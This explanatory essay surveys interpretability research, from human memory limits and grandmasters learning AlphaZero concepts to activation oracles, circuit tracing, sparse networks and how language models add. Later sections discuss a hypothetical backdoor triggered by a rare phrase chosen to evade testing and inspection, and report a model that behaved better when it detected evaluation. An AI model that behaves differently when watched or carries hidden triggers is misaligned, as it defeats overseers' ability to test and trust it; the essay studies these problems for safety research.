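In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. The items can be large, though. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most children but three to anyone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. An explanation's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to take in, so researchers have to test explanations on people.

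*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used invented sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A rule might say that an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had to predict what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether changing one fact would alter that. The study recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

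Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each new concept added about six. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when the rules spelled it out every time. Naming a recurring concept is a standard way to shorten a description, so making an explanation shorter may not make it easier to follow.

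The comparison between rules and concepts isn't quite fair. Participants could skip rules that didn't apply, but they needed every concept to reach the answer. Each question was also about a different alien, so the study measured the difficulty of using a new concept but not the benefit of having used it for years.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. But the longest set had only ten rules, and most of the recruits had already dropped out of the analysis, so we can't conclude that people would cope with a hundred. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer "what if" questions than to make predictions, and they got more of them wrong.

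### Eight visible numbers can be worse than none

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that predicted each price as a weighted sum of its inputs. Some participants had a formula with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

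Participants guessed each prediction before it appeared. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed best, and those who could see all eight weights did worst, behind people who saw no weights. Their explanation was complete and perfectly accurate, but it seems to have hindered them. This comparison was unplanned, but the result was the same in the first two experiments.

Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the eight-input prediction exactly, so the participants hadn't reached a hard limit on what people can do. They were members of the public, and in those two experiments they received a flat $2.50 however well they guessed. An engineer who spent months on the same formula would surely master it, but a large language model contains far more than eight numbers.

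Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from how odd the apartment was. When they added a note in the last experiment pointing out that it was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who could see the weights also did better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the formula. Both remedies are easy to apply, but the note requires someone to know which cases are unusual.

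Neither study used a neural network, and both used explanations that fit on one screen. They still give reason to doubt that more detail about a network can only help. According to Queloz and Beckmann, people favour simple forms of understanding partly because their memory is finite.

### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

People can extend their limited memory and attention with paper, computers and patience, but it is less clear what to do when a network relies on a concept nobody has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish unfamiliar concepts that people can learn, with some effort or a good teacher, from what they call alien concepts, which the network relies on and people can't come to understand. If a network relies mostly on alien concepts, a short account of it will be no easier to understand than a long one.

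Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which denies that limits on what a person can take in will be a serious obstacle. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the principle, but they think interpretability research can't succeed unless some version of it is true. That is a reason to investigate the principle, though it isn't evidence for it.

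They also leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class. Until someone does, the strong form is hard to test, because its defenders could assign any network they failed to explain to a higher class. The problem with the weak form is that it could be true of a network that people understood in every respect except what determines when it deceives them.

The principle is adapted from computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that people are universal explainers in a similar sense. But the principle holds only if people can explain whatever they can simulate, and the person who had memorised every weight could simulate the network without being able to explain it.

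Some limits on what people can take in may be real. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a psychology paper, takes its name from Edwin Abbott's story of A. Square, who lives in a two-dimensional world and thinks it is the whole universe. The paper argues that psychologists make a similar mistake about human behaviour, partly because human cognition is limited and partly because simple explanations *feel* complete. If a network combines thousands of weak cues in a single judgement, there may be no simpler pattern for people to grasp.

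The evidence from chess networks is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, and they describe this as a drift toward alien representations. "Alien" may be too strong, because the network may have already used those ideas by the deeper layers and be computing which move to play. Failing to find a familiar concept also doesn't show that an incomprehensible one has replaced it.

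### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Trying to teach people a machine's concepts is a better test of whether they can learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* with four of the world's strongest chess players, all of whom have held world championship titles.

They first had to find some concepts. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations for which

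$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ for those along a worse one. A direction like this should correspond to something that the preferred plan brings about. (For things the plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.) Among the possible directions, they favoured those that involve few neurons.

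The researchers then discarded more than 98 percent of the candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, and 97.6 percent failed this test. They also required a concept to fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

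| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, which makes up for the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two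 of the next four.

This is encouraging, but the study is small and the paper describes no control group of players who studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more unusual moves. They did include such a control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned significantly less from random positions than from ones that illustrated a concept. The grandmasters' gain is also less certain than the paper reports. It gives a standard error of 0.12 for the average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but eight gains, three ties and two losses imply at least 0.3.

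The concepts had also already passed a test of teachability. The study can therefore show that some of what AlphaZero knows is new to people and learnable, so not every unfamiliar machine concept is alien. It can't show what proportion is learnable. The concepts that failed the test aren't necessarily alien, since many may have been useless or applied to only one position.

It is also hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and their description, roughly that tactical threats serve long-term aims, could apply to a lot of good chess. The grandmasters could apply some of the ideas to new positions and appreciate individual plans, which is part of understanding, but that doesn't give anyone a concept they can pass on in a sentence.

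### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, and two colleagues propose that people coin words for such concepts, because familiar words encourage researchers to see familiar things (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*). In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded everyone that what the neuron detects probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, and that someone still has to find out how.

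They also think that words settle at a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because it would hardly ever apply, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. They compare the overly specific word to a full account of a network's mechanism, and "thing" to testing only the network's outputs.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that long descriptions in existing words may be able to express any new concept, but they think this would be hopelessly clumsy. For example, somebody who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would struggle to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to introduce a new word if people will use it often. In the aliens experiment, a new concept slowed people down at first, so a word for something that comes up once is probably not worth learning.

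As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues gave a language model three new words by adding entries to its vocabulary, without changing its weights. One word made its responses keep to a requested length, and another made them more varied. Both convey human ideas to the network. Only the third stands for one of the network's own concepts, which is what it treats as a good response. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for this concept doesn't tell anyone what it means. People would still have to learn the meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did.

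### Thinking that one understands

Psychologists have found that people often overestimate their understanding. Those who do have no reason to be careful, as they could be if they knew a concept was beyond them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

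People were generally less confident that they understood the mechanisms after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Someone who can't name a capital notices at once, but a person can use a zipper for decades without noticing that they can't explain how it works.

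One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English makes this confusion easy. A person trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

Simplified accounts of networks can cause the same confusion. If someone reads that a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses a request, they could rate their understanding of refusal, write down step by step how a harmful request leads to a refusal, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating would probably be lower, because the account leaves those steps out. This could happen even if the account is true, because the person's mistake would be about how much they had understood.

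In the apartment study's first experiment, people trusted the visible two-input formula slightly more than the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, and the difference in trust wasn't significant in the second experiment. These ratings measure people's confidence in the formula rather than in their own understanding, so they don't directly test the illusion.

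The psychologist Daniel Heck replies to such worries that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists needn't suffer from an illusion of understanding as long as they treat their explanations as provisional. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), he recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before collecting data, and formal models, which require them to state exactly what they mean. Both would be easy to apply to a network. Someone who claims to understand when a network refuses requests could write down predictions of its responses to a hundred new ones before anyone runs it.

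### Explanations written by machines

If people have too little memory to study a large network and easily misjudge what they have learned, they might have an AI system study it for them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Each of these models, called an oracle, began as a copy of the network it explains.

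To ask a question, a researcher writes it out with one placeholder for each set of activations, for example three placeholders followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle reads the question, the method adds the activations $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction scales $v$ to length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as $h$. Activations from different layers therefore end up with similar lengths.

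The oracle then needs training questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the activations come from a chatbot with special instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. The second kind are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones that produced the activations.

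All these answers come from the text or the instructions, so nobody has to know beforehand what the activations mean. But the training also rewards an oracle for recovering information in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. The assistant that Huang, Choi and colleagues trained had a more relevant training signal, because it had to predict the network's behaviour.

Researchers tested the oracles by hiding information in networks and checking whether the oracles could find it. They trained 20 networks to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. In another test, a network followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that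 looked inside the network. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such tasks.

A score of 21 percent is impressive when the answer could be almost any word, but it also means that about four answers in five were false. The wording of a false answer may not show that it is wrong, because the training didn't teach the oracles to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles frequently guess wrong and often answer even when their confidence is low. A person who reads a single fluent answer therefore can't tell whether it is a guess.

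An oracle may answer a question about a network correctly without relying on what the network itself has computed. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and work out the answer from that. For instance, if a user has written an angry message, an oracle that says "the network thinks the user is angry" may only be inferring this from the message. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate.

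One way to check whether an oracle uses information beyond the text is to ask it about things the text doesn't mention. Researchers trained networks on the lives of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle only the activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for her favourite food and other details. With three open networks, the oracles were right about 14 percent of the time, up from about 5 percent without oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35 percent of the time. The networks themselves got more than 80 percent right when asked directly. The oracles evidently do use information beyond the text, but they miss most of what the network can produce. Some of it may not be in those activations, because the network might retrieve the favourite food only when a question requires it.

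*Building Better Activation Oracles* finds faults in the standard training data and proposes using better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text written by the network itself. These changes could make an oracle's answers more accurate, but it still wouldn't show how it reached them, which Karvonen and colleagues list as a drawback of the method. Karvonen and colleagues also found that for some practical tasks, such as detecting when a chatbot is making things up, prompting the network does well without an oracle.

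### Who understands when a machine does the reading?

Suppose an oracle examines the activations of a bank's network and reports that the network refused an applicant because it treated her postcode as a sign of unstable income. A manager can test this report by changing the postcode. If the application then does better, the manager understands something about the decision even though a machine wrote the explanation, just as people can understand eclipses from books they couldn't have written.

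Her test checks only part of the report. It confirms that the postcode matters, but not that the network connects it with unstable income. The network could instead be using the postcode as a proxy for the applicant's race, and changing the postcode would have the same effect in either case. To find out which is true, someone would have to identify what the network computes from the postcode and intervene on it. The manager could leave that work to engineers, as patients leave laboratory work to others, as long as someone does it and she knows which part of the report they have checked.

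A person who reads a simplified account of one decision may think she understands the network, when she has only a partly tested claim about that decision. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion of explanatory depth may grow as answers become easier to get, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can look up or ask an AI. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source.

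This also matters for Explanatory Optimism, because its strong form lets people use tools. If an oracle counts as a tool, the principle could be true just because a machine answers every question people ask. A more informative test would be to turn the oracle off, give the manager twenty new applications, and ask her which ones the network will refuse and what would change its decision.

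## What inspecting the parts adds, and what summaries leave out

Engineers have to look at the parts of a bank's network to find out what it computes from an applicant's postcode. The most developed method is to list the network's features and then map how they influence one another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the smaller of the company's commercial chatbots. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports what they learned with it.

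### From a list of features to a map

The inventory comes from a sparse autoencoder or one of its relatives. If $x$ stands for a layer's activations and $a$ for the list of feature strengths, the simplest version computes the list and then tries to rebuild the activations from it:

$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Training adjusts the two tables of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, to minimise

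$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second favours lists in which few features are active. Somebody then reads the passages of text that activate a feature and labels it, for example as "Texas".

This shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network gets from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which have a similar design but learn to predict a layer's *output* from its input. A transcoder can replace the layer's neurons, so the researchers could build a replacement model that computes with features. The one for Haiku has up to 30 million features.

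For any one prompt, they can then draw an attribution graph, in which the active features are points and arrows show their influence on each other. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, the arrow between them has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and $t$ becomes active if its incoming arrows add up to enough.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the network uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original network with California ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento".

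### What the map leaves out

The replacement model never rebuilds the activations exactly. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part as "error nodes", which make the final output match the original model's but which nobody can interpret. If the feature for saying "Austin" receives 5 units of input from the Texas feature, 3 from the capitals feature and 2 from an error node, the researchers can account for 80 percent of its input.

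In a small test network with 18 layers, the average was also 80 percent, weighted toward the features that mattered most. But only 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. We would expect roughly that if a fifth went missing at every step, since the average path had 2.3 steps and $0.8^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. On prompts that the network got right without being very confident, its best replacement model chose the same next token only half the time when the error nodes were left out.

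The graphs also treat attention as given, so they show what information moved between positions in the text but not why it moved. When Haiku picks "1945" from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to a feature that marks that option as correct, but doesn't show how the network identified it. In another example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes in the graph at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

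Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

They also had to simplify. An attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes about nine in ten of the points, which loses roughly 20 percent of the behaviour explained, and researchers group the remaining features by hand and describe the result in a few sentences. Component-by-component inspection therefore produces a summary too. It leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild or the program removed, while someone who starts with a high-level model leaves out whatever they didn't think of.

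The simplification can also distort what is left. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt about Copenhagen. One kind gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The other, whose features can contribute directly to all later layers, collapsed the chain into the first layer. The second graph is easier to read, but if the network works in stages, it misrepresents how the network computes its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder represented a deep circuit as a sum of shallow ones with the same outputs, and the usual penalty for having many active features favored this.

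A longer list of features isn't always more useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided "about to say *during*" into many narrower features. Larger transcoders divided it further.

### Networks built to be read

Another approach is to train a less tangled network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing nearly all of a network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

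They trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked when the researchers froze the rest of the network at its average activations, and the network did badly when they removed only the circuit.

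A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. A reasonable summary of what the network does, such as "it counts how deeply the list is nested," would not have led anyone to predict this.

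But these sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the capabilities of leading networks. Making a network of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. The researchers spent about a day explaining each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse networks remain uninterpreted.

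Another problem is that people mostly want to understand networks that already exist. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated the change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

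In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how much of a sparse network people could explain one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a large text where this changed the network's predictions most, and had a language model propose rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

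To test a rule for where the weight is needed, they switched the weight off everywhere the rule didn't apply, then only where it did. Suppose removing the weight everywhere adds 0.010 to the network's loss. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, the rule accounts for 80 percent of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009, those places account for 10 percent. The rule's score is the lower of 80 and 100 − 10, which is 80, above the pass mark of 75. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text.

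Under the strictest test, which used ten fresh samples of text, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse networks had a rule that passed. For two networks trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6 percent in the sparse one and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. For a small version of Pythia, it was 0.4 percent. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the most readable network, most non-zero weights had no rule that passed. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

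### How a language model adds

Arithmetic is a good test of what inspection adds, because everybody has a short account of how to do it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

The attribution graph showed a quite different method. One set of features estimated the answer as near 92. Another set encoded the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95 without carrying. The network had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in astronomical tables and in references to journals. For instance, if a journal's first volume would have appeared in 1960, the year of volume 36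 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already concluded that language models don't use a single method for arithmetic. They studied four networks, including two versions of Llama 3, and found that about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most correct answers. Nearly all of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made those answers slightly more likely. Others responded to even numbers or to numbers in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such rules each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they are enough to produce it.

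To check this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the sums the rule covered, and by less on other sums. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules of thumb rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised table.

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reported that language models do have an algorithm. They studied three networks, two of which, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues had also used. They found that each network represents a number $a$ by its size and its position on four dials:

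$$a \;\mapsto\; \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

The dial with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ shows whether the number is odd. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the network adds by turning the dials, as the small networks that learned clock arithmetic do. For 36 + 59, the $T = 10$ dial starts at 6, turns forward 9 positions, and stops at 5.

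They tested this on GPT-J by replacing its activations for a number with activations computed from the formula's nine values. At the best layer, this had about 86 percent of the effect of the real activations. But they couldn't isolate the step in which the network turns the dials, and they say it may also use other methods.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the network represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with those representations. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the two-position dial, and one that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be reading the number's approximate size. In the pizza network, too, each neuron looked arbitrary until researchers saw that together they approximated an integral. Nikankin and colleagues accept that networks use these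 wave-like features but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

They do disagree about whether the neurons together carry out an algorithm, meaning one method that works the same way for all numbers. The answer depends on the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The network has an algorithm if the neurons there turn the dials by a general formula, but not if they only cover many separate cases. The networks' mistakes don't settle the question. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums right, and its errors could come from gaps in its rules or from reading its dials imprecisely. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two kinds of evidence by following a sum through the layers of a version of Llama 3.

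Newer evidence gives some support to a general method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 handles hours, days and months, and found that it does ordinary addition first and then converts the result. To find the month eight months after October, it would add 10 and 8 to get 18, then turn 18 into June. It does not use a twelve-position dial for months, although small networks can learn to add that way in one step. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons that the network reuses for all three kinds of problem. It studied only one network, so others may work differently.

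Inspecting Llama's parts matters to someone who wants to know which sums it will get wrong, or to repair it, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it can add. Without inspecting them, someone studying how it handles months would look for a dial-like mechanism that the network doesn't use.

### Dangerous behaviour may be an exception

The most important argument for inspecting the parts is that summaries leave out exceptions. Suppose a chatbot behaves well unless a request contains one particular phrase, which appears in one request in a hundred million. An account that omits the phrase will match the network's behavior on 99.999999 percent of requests. Somebody who tests a million typical requests has about a 1 percent chance of coming across the phrase.

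Looking for the shortest description doesn't help. If the exception takes 200 bits to state, including it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 200 bits on the data collected so far. The exception saves nothing if the phrase has never appeared in that data, and anyone who planted the exception would choose a phrase that was unlikely to appear there.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023), a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, gives this as one of the main reasons for studying networks in detail. He points out that people concerned with safety want to be able to say that a network will *never* lie, while machine learning mostly deals with averages. With a complete list of features, researchers might be able to check each feature instead of trying endless possible prompts. Olah also thinks a good detailed theory should predict where a simpler one fails, as molecular physics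 predicts that the ideal gas law breaks down when a gas turns into a liquid. Analyzing the bracket circuit allowed a prediction of this kind on a small scale.

Inspection misses exceptions too, and current methods seem especially likely to miss rare ones. Training a transcoder minimises its average error over a large sample of text. A phrase that hardly ever appears contributes almost nothing to that average, so training does little to produce a feature for it. The exception would probably end up in an error node, as the scrambled request for malicious software did. A graph that accounts for 80 percent of the influence therefore doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of revealing a hidden danger.

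An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so somebody would already need to know the secret phrase. Testing weights one at a time has the same weakness, because a weight that matters only when the phrase appears would look useless when tested on text without it.

Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem should reduce suspicion only slightly. Proofs would cover every case, but the structureless noise in real networks makes them impractical so far. So inspection can help people find exceptions that ordinary testing would probably miss, but nobody can yet use it to show that none remain.

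### Should researchers aim for complete understanding?

In 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of reverse-engineering nearly all of a network. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for each problem, and tries the simplest method that might work.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 reducing their error, but it was never clear what a given error meant for understanding a network. The team learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on new kinds of text than an ordinary one, but this mostly turned out to be false.

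One example of the pragmatic approach comes from Anthropic. Tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that its rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but the network had also become better at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They did not need an inventory of the network's features to do this, but they could not be sure that the direction captured all of its awareness of being tested.

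Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, defends the original goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but the programmer won't know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Gao also rejects the idea that complete understanding is too vague to measure. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. One next step Gao suggests is building a fully readable network as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

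A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no person could hold all the detail of a capable network in mind, which resembles the argument from size. Gao's supporters might answer that a person only has to look up the detail relevant to one question. But the commenter says that to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to rule out that something elsewhere in the network changes it. If the person settles for being fairly confident, it is unclear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to complete certainty, but confidence comes in degrees. Somebody who knew that the bracket circuit takes an average had good reason to be more confident about long lists than somebody who had only tested short ones.

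Olah suggests instead that even an enormous inventory may be organised in a way that makes it easy to understand, as a database with millions of entries can be. In image networks, features often come in families. For example, there may be a detector for curves at each angle, and the connections between the detectors change regularly with the angle. Language models seem to have features for a particular word in a particular language. With 50,000 words and 100 languages, there could be 5 million such features, but a person could understand them as one family with two variables, word and language.

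Olah called these hopes extremely speculative in 2023, and most of the examples came from image networks. The many overlapping features for "during" don't form such a neat family, though the transcoder could be causing this rather than the network. Olah also never meant the inventory to be the final account. Programmers don't think in terms of a computer's basic instructions, but they can inspect them to check what a program does. On this view, researchers study the parts so they can trust a simpler account of the whole.

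Work published in 2026 includes both simplified accounts and studies of individual parts. Olah helped write the account of the chatbot as a character, which is very far from an inventory of components, though it draws on features as evidence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used Gao's sparse networks to study individual weights. If Cammarata's claim about neurons is right, complete inventories will be much easier to produce, but other researchers dispute the claim.

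Some researchers now use the detailed maps without trying to understand them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a program to recognise, from the shape of an attribution graph, when a network had made a reasoning mistake, and then corrected some of the mistakes by changing individual features. The shapes that indicated mistakes differed between kinds of problem, so a program trained to spot errors in arithmetic may not recognise them in logic.
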